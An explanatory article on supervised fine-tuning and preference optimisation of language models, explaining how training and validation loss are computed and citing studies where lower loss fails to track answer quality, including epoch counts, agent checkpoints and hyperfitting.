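# Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and why training loss can mislead about quality

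## What are the two stages, and what does each train on?

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation are the two training stages that commonly turn a raw language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model instructions with example answers and train it to reproduce those answers. In preference optimisation, they give it pairs of answers to the same instruction, one of which a judge preferred, and train it to favour the preferred kind. Both stages work by lowering a number called the loss, which developers can watch fall during training. The loss does not directly measure whether the model writes good answers, which is what developers want, but seeing it fall makes it tempting to treat it as a measure of progress.

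A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text.

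The result, a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly produced George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. The continuation is plausible as web text but very poor as a reply.

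### Loss, epochs and overfitting

An SFT example might pair the instruction "Why is the sky blue? Answer in one sentence" with the human-written answer "Air scatters blue light more than red light." For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. During SFT, the model receives the instruction and the first two words of the answer, and the training program looks up the probability the model gives to "blue" as the next word. If the probability is 0.5, the loss for that word is minus the natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.11. The training loss, known in this case as the negative log-likelihood (NLL), is the average of these losses over the answer's tokens and over many examples.

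Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on a few examples. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can later use an earlier one instead of the last.

They also keep some examples out of training and compute the same loss on those, which is called the validation loss or evaluation loss. Early on, the two losses usually fall together. If the training loss then keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise, the model is overfitting, which means it is fitting peculiarities of its training examples, such as the exact wording of an answer it has now been trained on five times.

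### The same instruction, two kinds of data

An SFT record for the question about the sky contains the instruction and one answer. Everything in that answer is a target, including the physics, the brevity and even the choice of "scatters" over "bends" or "spreads". The record doesn't mark which of these features matter.

A preference record contains the same instruction with two answers, so the model learns from a comparison. The chosen answer might be the sentence above, and the rejected one a correct but four-paragraph lecture on optics. The label shows that the short answer was preferred for this instruction, but not why, which could be its length or its plain words. It also doesn't certify the chosen answer as correct, because that answer only had to be better than the rejected one.

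An experiment by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) in *Olmo 3*, the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much the comparison adds. They began with a 7-billion-parameter SFT model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on answers from a stronger outside model, Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. They then used the same answers as the chosen halves of preference pairs, with rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. Training on these pairs raised the average to 72.9, although the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. They conjecture that the model had already trained on better answers than these, so it had nothing left to gain by imitating them but could still learn from the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

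### With a reward model, or without one

The older of the two main ways to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first use the preference pairs to train a separate reward model to give higher scores to the kind of answer people prefer. The language model then writes answers to many instructions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process takes a lot of computation and can be unstable.

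*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reinforcement learning loop and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Under a standard assumption about how preferences arise from hidden quality scores, the reward can be expressed through the model's own probabilities, so DPO needs no separate reward model. Its loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. During DPO, the model generates no text; the training program only computes the probabilities the model assigns to answers already in the dataset.

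The frozen copy is the reference model, usually the SFT model as it stood when preference training began. It is used to limit how far training moves the model. In RLHF, a penalty grows as the trained model's output distribution moves away from the reference model's, a distance measured as KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data, and that without this limit the trained model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. DPO builds the limit into the loss itself, which depends on how far each answer's probability has moved from its probability under the reference model.

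The two methods also differ in whose answers they learn from. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the "policy", so answers it generated itself are on-policy data and all others are off-policy. PPO trains on fresh on-policy answers throughout. Basic DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Even if the SFT model wrote every answer in it, each training step moves the model a little further from the one that wrote them. In many datasets, including the Qwen pairs above, other models wrote the answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses reinforcement learning with a reward model instead of DPO so that the reward applies to the model's own answers.

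### Why SFT usually comes first

SFT comes first partly because preference optimisation needs answers worth comparing, and a base model that drifts off topic, such as from presidents to gambling law, is a poor source of them. After SFT, the model already replies in the right form, so the comparisons can focus on finer differences.

Another reason to fine-tune first is that DPO works best when the reference model is close to the model that produced the preference pairs. For one dialogue dataset, Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT model, so they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers, then ran DPO.

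The first stage may also set a model's stance on contested topics, as well as the form of its replies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to models at successive checkpoints, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 in roughly the first tenth of the training steps. DPO on a popular preference dataset then shifted the neutral share by only 0.10 to 0.13 on the three topics they report. They attribute this to the data, in which chosen and rejected answers mostly took the same stance. Preference optimisation did shift the models' stances when they used synthetic pairs that differed clearly in stance. Their phrase for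 the second stage, "rarely realigns", is perhaps a little strong, since a related method called SimPO moved the neutral share on climate change by 0.24 with the ordinary dataset. But their explanation makes sense, because training on a pair of answers that share a trait should do little to change that trait.

This order is not required. Ettinger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

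### From InstructGPT to Olmo 3

The standard sequence took shape at OpenAI with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built from the base model GPT-3 and the work of about 40 contractors. It had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset held about 13,000 training prompts.
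2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model answers per prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team trained a reward model on these pairs.
3. The SFT model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, with no human labels, and PPO trained it to raise its reward-model score. A penalty held it near the SFT model.

The contractors ended up preferring the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

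The recipe for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, also puts SFT before DPO, but almost everything else differs. Its SFT dataset has about 2.27 million examples, mostly with answers from other language models, and training runs for two epochs. DPO then runs for one epoch on preference data that draws on a pool of 200,000 prompts. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post from inside the team, defends DPO as cheap, stable and easy to iterate on "despite its critics".

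The next stage, which InstructGPT did not have, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks that a program can check, either by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code against tests. Ettinger and colleagues used about 105,000 prompts for this stage and mixed in open-ended chat, which a language model graded. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 57.6 after SFT, 62.7 after DPO and 64.6 after RLVR. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it scored 77.9, 75.9 and 88.2 after the same stages, so DPO lowered the score slightly and RLVR raised it well above the SFT level.

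Language models now commonly go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, treats all three as typical of a modern training recipe.

### Two ways to judge a model

At any checkpoint in such a pipeline, a developer can judge the model in two quite different ways.

One way to evaluate a model is to compute the probability it assigns to text that somebody else wrote. Validation loss and the DPO loss on held-out pairs are both scores of this type. They take little compute, aren't affected by inconsistent grading, and don't require the model to generate any text.

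The other is to have the model write answers and then grade them. For human grading, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7. They also computed a win rate, which is how often a grader prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed opponent, in their case the SFT model with 175 billion parameters. Against an equally good opponent, the win rate should be near 50 per cent.

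In model grading, another language model replaces the human grader. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare machine summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people, and DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO's. When the two methods were compared directly, human raters preferred DPO's summary 58 per cent of the time. With GPT-4 as the grader, the figure was 47 or 54 per cent depending on the wording of the prompt, so a win rate depends on the grader as well as the model.

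Developers already use the second kind of judgement when choosing a checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues picked their SFT checkpoint by benchmark scores and then by reading replies to a set of informal questions, which they call a "vibe test". Ouyang and colleagues had good reason not to pick theirs by validation loss, because it began to rise after one epoch while human ratings kept improving with more epochs.

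Loss can still be informative. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares nine base models from the Qwen and Llama families on four datasets, before any fine-tuning. On every dataset, models with lower loss on test text gave better graded answers than others in the same family. But on some datasets, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of the same size and still got worse grades. This leaves open when a model's loss on text written by others predicts the quality of its own text.

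## What does the supervised fine-tuning loss measure?

The SFT loss measures how well a model predicts the tokens of an example answer. For a conversation made up of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, it is

L = −(1/M) Σᵢ mᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to token tᵢ after all the tokens before it. The mask mᵢ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the others, and M is the number of tokens that count. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) uses a loss of this form, with the mask at 0 for every token of the prompt. There the sum and M run over a whole batch of answers, so a 500-token answer carries fifty times the weight of a 10-token one.

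Developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that training on prompt tokens wastes part of the training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. In longer conversations, such as those in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), only the assistant's turns count towards the loss, while the user's turns remain as context. A mask can also cover part of an answer. The geometry-aware method keeps some wrong answers in the training text but masks everything in them except a closing tag that marks them as unverified, so the model learns to label such answers without learning to write them.

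The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its token losses add up to the negative logarithm of that probability. If a 50-token answer has a mean loss of 0.40, the total is 20, and the answer's probability is about two in a billion. Even at a low loss, the model will almost never write a long reference answer word for word. The quality of what it writes instead depends partly on how a program turns the model's probabilities into text.

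### Greedy decoding and sampling

In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. In sampling, it draws the next token at random according to the tokens' probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values concentrate them on the most likely tokens until sampling becomes greedy decoding, and higher values flatten them. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens.

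The SFT loss uses the model's unmodified probabilities. A small change in them can leave greedy output unchanged or reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the size of the change in loss does not indicate which has happened.

### Teacher forcing

During training, the model predicts each token from the reference text before it, regardless of what the model would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing, a term that *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) credits to Williams and Zipser (1989). Suppose that after "Air scatters" a model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue", the reference word, only 0.3. The loss for "blue" is high, at 1.20, but the next prediction still starts from "Air scatters blue". Greedy decoding would choose "red", and the loss doesn't measure what the model would write after that.

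*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained with supervised fine-tuning never learns to recover from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

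A common calculation can overstate how seriously small errors add up over a long output. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 86 per cent. But this counts every departure from the reference as an error, and many departures are harmless rewordings. It also assumes that nothing corrects a mistake later, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a program could check the output during generation and backtrack.

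When a task requires exact output, results under teacher forcing and free generation do differ. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which studies how to compress text so that a model can reproduce it, found that 99 per cent token accuracy under teacher forcing did not guarantee that the model would reproduce the text correctly when generating from its own output.

A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that mapped words to numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They edited the conversation history to vary the share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models still showed the effect, but models that reason at length before answering largely did not.

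How much this matters for ordinary text is less clear. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found a considerable drop in quality when an audio model ran on its own output, but cites experiments suggesting that such errors may have little effect on text models. A running total is unusually sensitive to early errors, since one wrong number makes the later ones wrong, whereas a clumsy word early in a paragraph usually does no lasting harm.

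One remedy is to train on the model's own output. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 prompts with answers from a stronger model, which brought it to 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME. They then had it write its own solutions while a stronger model graded every token, and it reached 70 per cent after about 77,000 more prompts. They estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70 per cent. The method changes the training signal as well as the contexts, so the reduction in prompts may not come entirely from exposing the model to its own mistakes.

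Teacher forcing can also produce a low loss when the model hasn't learned to solve the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point. The prompt lists all the connections, and the model must list the stops on the path that ends at a given goal. To choose the first stop, the model has to work out which path leads to the goal, but after that it only has to look up which stop comes next. Teacher forcing supplies the correct first stop, so the model can predict all the later ones without solving the puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models of two different architectures failed on new puzzles of the same kind.

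This failure would barely raise the average loss. On a puzzle with two paths and a ten-token answer, a model that guesses the first token and predicts the other nine perfectly has a mean loss of just 0.07, yet gets half its answers wrong.

### Every token has the same weight

The mean loss gives a comma the same weight as a word that reverses the advice. For example, a 50-token answer about two medicines might contain the words "It is not safe to take them together" and have a mean loss of 0.40. After "It is", the model gives "not" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" the remaining 0.4.

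Suppose that after more training, the loss on each of the other 49 tokens has dropped by 0.05, which lowers the total by 2.45. The probability of "not" has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, which raises its loss by 1.10, from 0.51 to 1.61. The total still falls from 20 to about 18.65, and the mean from 0.40 to about 0.373, which looks like progress on a chart of the loss.

The effect on the advice depends on the decoding method:

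| Method | Chance of "not" before | Chance of "not" after |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 69% | 6% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

The probability of "not" could have dropped to about 0.05 before the mean loss returned to 0.40.

Training on this answer alone would not lower the probability of "not". The loss pushes up each reference token's score with a strength of 1 minus the token's probability, so "not" would get a fairly strong push of 0.4, while a routine word at 0.95 would get only 0.05. The fall would have to come from training on other examples, perhaps many answers that begin "It is safe to". It could also happen in a held-out answer, where the change would show up in the validation loss but no training would correct it.

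In practice, average loss can change for reasons unrelated to the important words. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean loss, between sentences that differ only in a key word or two. On a test of stereotypes, the key words accounted for at most about half of the difference in perplexity, and even the full stops contributed.

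Researchers disagree about which tokens should get more weight. Shen and colleagues argue that routine tokens are so numerous that they use up most of the training effort before the model learns the rare, decisive ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, focus instead on low-probability tokens. They had Gemini 3 Pro label the tokens of reference answers as either essential to the reasoning or replaceable, and looked up the probability a small Qwen model gave to each. Essential tokens mostly had high probabilities, while most low-probability tokens were replaceable. A token with probability 0.1 adds about 45 times as much to the loss as one with probability 0.95, so on this account much of the loss reflects wording that could just as well have been different.

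Their method, ProFit, therefore ignores reference tokens whose current probability is below a threshold. After training on 2,000 examples with ProFit, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 52.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 41.4 after ordinary SFT and 40.9 without fine-tuning. On grade-school mathematics, ordinary SFT cut the model's score from 82.5 to 55.4, while ProFit raised it to 87.6. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, ProFit averaged only 0.3 points more than ordinary SFT. Another weakness is that ProFit may discard a decisive but improbable word, such as "not" with a probability of 0.2.

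### One reference among many good answers

The SFT loss compares the model with one reference answer, although most instructions have many good ones. All the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the reference's probability lowers the total for all other answers. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) proves that, for a model that scores a set of candidate answers, each training step on a single reference lowers the score of every other candidate, including the correct ones. The more probable a candidate already was, the more its score is lowered. Liu and colleagues derive the same result for single tokens, where the loss lowers the scores of valid paraphrases as well as mistakes.

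The loss can therefore also rise sharply while the output stays the same or improves. For example, the reference might be the ten-word sentence "Air scatters blue light more than it scatters red wavelengths", where each word is again one token. At the first nine positions, the model's most probable word matches the reference and has a probability of 0.8. At the tenth, the most probable word is "light", and "wavelengths" has a probability of only 0.1. The mean loss is 0.43.

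After further training, the probability of each of the nine matching words has risen to 0.99, while that of "wavelengths" has fallen to 0.0001. The nine words now add almost nothing to the loss, but "wavelengths" contributes 9.21, up from 2.30, so the mean loss more than doubles, to 0.93. Greedy decoding still produces the same correct sentence, ending in "red light". Sampling has become more reliable, because the chance of getting all nine opening words as written has risen from 13 to 91 per cent. If the reference had used "light" instead of "wavelengths", the same model would have had a very low loss.

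The loss also doesn't measure whether the model's other answers are correct, because it depends only on the probability of the reference. Suppose the instruction is to name a number whose square is 9, and the reference is 3. One model answers 3 or −3 with equal probability, and another answers 3 or 9 with equal probability. Both have a loss of 0.69, but the first is always right and the second is wrong half the time.

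Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) prove in *Entropy Regularization* that minimising the loss can select the worse model. In their example, each question has two correct answers and a wrong one, and the training data shows one of the correct answers, chosen by coin toss. A model that splits its probability evenly between the correct answers has a training loss of 0.69 and is never wrong. A second model gives 5/8 to the answer shown in the training data, 1/8 to the other correct answer and 1/4 to the wrong one. Its training loss is lower, at 0.47, so minimising the loss selects this model even though it is wrong a quarter of the time.

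Validation loss would show the problem with that rival model. On new questions, the model can only guess which correct answer appears in the data, so its mean loss would be about 1.27. But validation loss would not distinguish the two models in the squares example if the held-out references also always gave 3. Dhanakshirur and colleagues add a penalty for spreading probability over many outputs and report that this consistently improved accuracy on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

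Liu and colleagues had little success with adding more reference answers. Using three answers per instruction instead of one raised scores slightly on some mathematics problems but lowered them from 34.1 to 33.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They suspect that the different answers pulled training in conflicting directions.

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, kept one reference but did not require the model to match it token by token. The model wrote its own answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded those close in overall meaning to the reference, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method reached a win rate of 26.3 per cent on AlpacaEval, a model-graded test of instruction following, against 21.0 per cent after SFT on the same data. On another dataset, however, the SFT version solved 65 per cent of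 a set of coding problems and the version trained for similarity solved 57 per cent, perhaps because a small difference in wording can break a program.

### The ceiling on a perfect fit

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the SFT loss reaches its minimum when the model gives every answer, including the poor ones, the same probability as it has in the data. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) work out what this implies for the common practice of running SFT on only the chosen answers in preference data.

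In their setting, a starting model writes two independent answers to each prompt, a judge chooses one, and SFT trains on the chosen answers. Define an answer's average preference as the probability that the judge prefers it to a fresh answer from the starting model. If SFT fits the chosen answers perfectly, the new model's win rate against the starting model is

win rate = 0.5 + 2 × variance of the average preference

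with the variance taken over the starting model's answers to a prompt and then averaged over prompts. If all its answers are equally good, the variance is zero and SFT gains nothing.

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and the judge always prefers A to B but picks at random when the two answers in a pair are identical. A's average preference is then 0.75, because it always beats B and ties with itself, and B's is 0.25. The variance is 0.0625, so the win rate after perfect SFT is 62.5 per cent. A model that always gave A would reach 75 per cent.

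The shortfall comes from pairs in which both answers are B. These pairs make up a quarter of the data, and their chosen answer is always B. A model that fits the data perfectly must therefore give B a quarter of the time, even though the judge never preferred B to A. Giving B less often would raise both the win rate and the loss.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that if the starting model has at least three possible answers to a prompt, the win rate is below 100 per cent. A short argument lowers this limit to two thirds, however much the answers differ in quality. The win rate equals twice the probability that one random answer beats two others in separate comparisons. Among any three answers, at most one can beat both of the others, so by symmetry that probability is at most one third.

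Stricter selection raises the limit. If the starting model writes four answers to each prompt and the judge keeps the best, A makes up 15/16 of the training data in the example above, and perfect SFT reaches a win rate of about 72 per cent. Each training example requires generating four answers instead of two.

Zhang and Ranganath also compared the theory with training results, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a second model as the judge. On a dataset of assistant conversations, SFT's measured win rates were in line with the predictions. Reinforcement learning has a higher theoretical limit but fell well short of it. In that experiment, SFT's training target limited its win rate more than any failure to reach that target did.

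## Does a lower validation loss after supervised fine-tuning mean better answers?

A lower validation loss usually means better answers when a developer compares models that started from the same base model and trained for one pass over the same examples. It is a less reliable guide when comparing checkpoints from one long training run, because the loss often reaches its lowest point well before the answers stop improving.

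Some early evidence came from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained its SFT models for 16 epochs, and human ratings kept improving after the validation loss had begun to rise. Longer training also raised the scores from their reward model, so they chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts. The reward model was a fair substitute for human graders. In one test, such models predicted which answer a contractor would prefer 70 to 72 per cent of the time, close to the rate of about 73 per cent at which two contractors agreed with each other.

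Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *LIMA* (2023), where they fine-tuned a language model on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) recounts that perplexity on held-out text rose during fine-tuning while the quality of the model's answers kept improving. Zhou and colleagues therefore picked checkpoints by hand, comparing them on a small development set of held-out prompts.

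### Different settings, one epoch

Developers had some reason to trust loss, because in pretraining it predicts average benchmark performance well, though it predicts performance on individual tasks less reliably. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, tests whether loss can also be trusted in SFT. All three work at Baseten, which sells model hosting and training. Their four datasets come from its customers' tasks, which they label support, leasing, security and docs.

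They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B for one epoch on 5,000 examples from one dataset at a time. Between runs they changed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples per step. They used both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

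For each fine-tuned model, they computed the loss on 200 held-out reference answers. They also had the model write its own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-5.5 graded these by criteria the company had worked out with the customer. Four runs produced text that never ended, which left 220 runs with usable grades.

The results are Spearman correlations, which compare the models' ranking by loss with their ranking by grade. The correlation would be −1 if a lower loss always came with a higher grade, and about 0 if the rankings were unrelated. With the base model, dataset and tuning method held fixed, it ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that choosing a run by its loss is sound under these conditions.

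The correlation was weakest for Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning. On two of the four datasets, leasing and support, its loss barely varied between settings and had almost no correlation with the grades. The correlation was strongest for the same model with LoRA, where the learning rates covered a hundredfold range and some were far too high. Loss may therefore be more useful for spotting a badly tuned run than for choosing between two good ones.

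A comparison of two optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights at each step, fits this reading. On every dataset, the newer one, Muon, matched the standard AdamW's validation loss or beat it by at most 0.012. The task grades differed by 0.015 on average, which is too little to detect with 200 prompts. On IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, models trained with Muon averaged 0.09 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

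The tuning method also needs to stay fixed. Full fine-tuning's loss was equal to or lower than LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, though the difference was usually small. In a separate set of longer runs, LoRA's task grades were as good as full fine-tuning's or better.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether flatness, which describes how little the loss rises when the weights shift slightly, could distinguish between models with similar losses. Some earlier work had linked flatter models to better performance on new tasks. Across the 220 runs, flatness did not reliably predict the task grades. When two models' losses were within 0.01 of each other, the flatter one had the higher grade in 57 to 77 per cent of cases, so there may be a weak effect. Flatness was more closely related to IFEval scores, but that comparison used only eight models.

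Loss probably looks more useful here than it would elsewhere because of how the company built its data. A model drafted each training answer, the customer's evaluation graded the draft and explained its faults, and the model revised it until it passed. The same evaluation then graded the fine-tuned models. Every reference answer had already passed that evaluation, so a model that predicted the references well was also likely to write answers that scored well. Many datasets contain mediocre references, which weakens this link.

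O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is not independent of the training data, and they use IFEval as an outside check. Their employer has a commercial interest in fine-tuning recipes that look dependable. The datasets belong to its customers, so the test is hard for others to repeat.

### More epochs on the same examples

Loss and grades stopped agreeing when O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of epochs. They trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs on the same 5,000 examples. Between untuned and fine-tuned models, lower loss did usually go with better grades. The untuned models had a loss several times higher, and their grades were much lower on three of the four tasks.

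For every combination of 8-billion-parameter model, dataset and tuning method, the validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then kept rising through the eighth. On the harder tasks, it ended 40 to 120 per cent above its minimum. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model overfitted even more. The task grades, however, held steady or rose through all eight epochs, so stopping at the lowest loss would not have improved them and might have lowered them slightly.

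The extra epochs did worsen results on other tasks. In about half of the combinations, IFEval scores fell as epochs increased. For Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning on the support data, the score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Training on one customer's task also lowered the grades on the other three. After eight epochs, those grades were 0.05 to 0.44 lower than the untuned model's.

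Because of this erosion, O'Neill and colleagues recommend about two epochs. The loss happened to be lowest at that point, so stopping there would have been sensible for a model that also has to handle other instructions. But the loss on support answers does not measure whether the model can still follow unrelated instructions, and one pair of runs shows how far that loss and that ability can diverge.

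In that test, they trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs, once with the usual schedule, in which the learning rate shrinks towards the end, and once with a constant rate. The validation losses were almost identical, at 0.14 for the usual schedule and 0.13 for the constant rate. But the constant-rate model was much worse at following instructions, scoring 0.15 on IFEval compared with 0.39, and its task grade was also lower. This was a single pair, but it shows that models with nearly equal losses on the same data can behave very differently.

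Fresh examples lowered the loss more dependably than repeated ones. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with passes over 10,000 different ones, keeping the total amount of training the same, the loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16 per cent. It is less clear whether the answers also improved, because the researchers graded these models on only 50 prompts per task.

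### Agents that search for answers

Studies of agents (models that work over several turns and use tools such as a search engine) have found a similar gap between loss and success. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, researchers at Stanford and New York University fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The model could search up to four times before answering. The researchers trained it on 1,000 questions, each with one to four demonstrations from a much larger Qwen model.

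The researchers saved a checkpoint after every epoch and computed its validation loss on demonstrations for 818 held-out questions. They also tested each checkpoint on 3,000 other questions. In 10 of the 11 runs for which they recorded the validation loss, it was lowest after the first epoch. In all 11, the success rate peaked in the third epoch or later.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have reduced the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. The largest reduction was in a seven-epoch run with one demonstration per question, in which the agent answered 45.4 per cent of questions correctly after one epoch and 52.1 per cent after six. The validation loss rose in steps, each at the start of another pass over the same demonstrations.

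These differences are probably slight overestimates. Each checkpoint made only one attempt per question, so its success rate has a margin of error of about ±1.8 points, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. A difference of 2.1 points could be mostly noise, but 6.7 points is much too large for that, and the direction was the same in every run.

A likely reason for the gap is that the loss penalises any departure from the demonstration's wording, but an agent can word its searches differently and still find the right article and answer correctly.

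Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more mixed evidence in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about images using web tools, and edited the demonstrations before training. One version removed unproductive steps. Another also merged steps that served the same purpose, and a third merged steps more freely. In both merged versions, a language model rewrote the combined reasoning to read smoothly.

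This table gives the validation loss, followed by the average accuracy on four benchmarks, for each version:

| Training step | Dead ends removed | Strict merging | Looser merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.645; 47.9% | 0.649; 47.7% | 0.655; 46.6% |
| 600 | 0.644; 50.0% | 0.648; 47.7% | 0.653; 46.9% |
| 800 | 0.695; 46.5% | 0.700; 47.9% | 0.706; 47.2% |
| End of training | 0.744; 45.1% | 0.750; 48.1% | 0.754; 47.6% |

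The last row shows the final recorded loss, from step 1,350, and the accuracy at step 1,396. The loss was lowest at step 600 for all three versions. With dead ends removed, accuracy was also highest at step 600 and had fallen by 4.9 points by the end of training. With merged steps, accuracy rose slowly until the end of training while the loss also rose.

Chen and colleagues conclude that developers who train on merged demonstrations should choose checkpoints by task accuracy. Their results support this only weakly. They tested four checkpoints of each version, and accuracy on the merged versions rose by only 0.4 and 0.7 points between step 600 and the end. The four benchmarks have about 1,100 questions in total, so gains this small could easily be due to chance. Accuracy changed more in the first version, where it fell after step 600, and the loss would have predicted that fall correctly.

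### Hyperfitting

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) took overfitting much further, to what they call hyperfitting. They trained base models for 20 epochs on only 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was close to zero.

To test the results, they took 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News and gave each model the first 32 tokens to continue. Human annotators then compared the model's continuation with the original author's. The table shows how often they preferred the model's version or judged the two equally good, for texts with a total length of 256 tokens:

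| Model | Original, greedy decoding | Original, sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | not tested | 52.4% |

The annotators preferred the hyperfitted models' text, but the models were far worse at predicting text that people had written. On the same 300 texts, the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 13.1 to 103, equivalent to a rise in mean loss from 2.57 to 4.63.

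The hyperfitted model's loss is high because its predictions are extremely confident. In a passage about press coverage of Manchester City, the original Llama model gave "United" a probability of 42 per cent after "Manchester", and "City" 21 per cent. The hyperfitted model gave "United" 93 per cent and "City" 2 per cent. The loss on "City" therefore rose from 1.56 to 3.91, although both models ranked "United" first. Many such words in a text add up to a very high loss.

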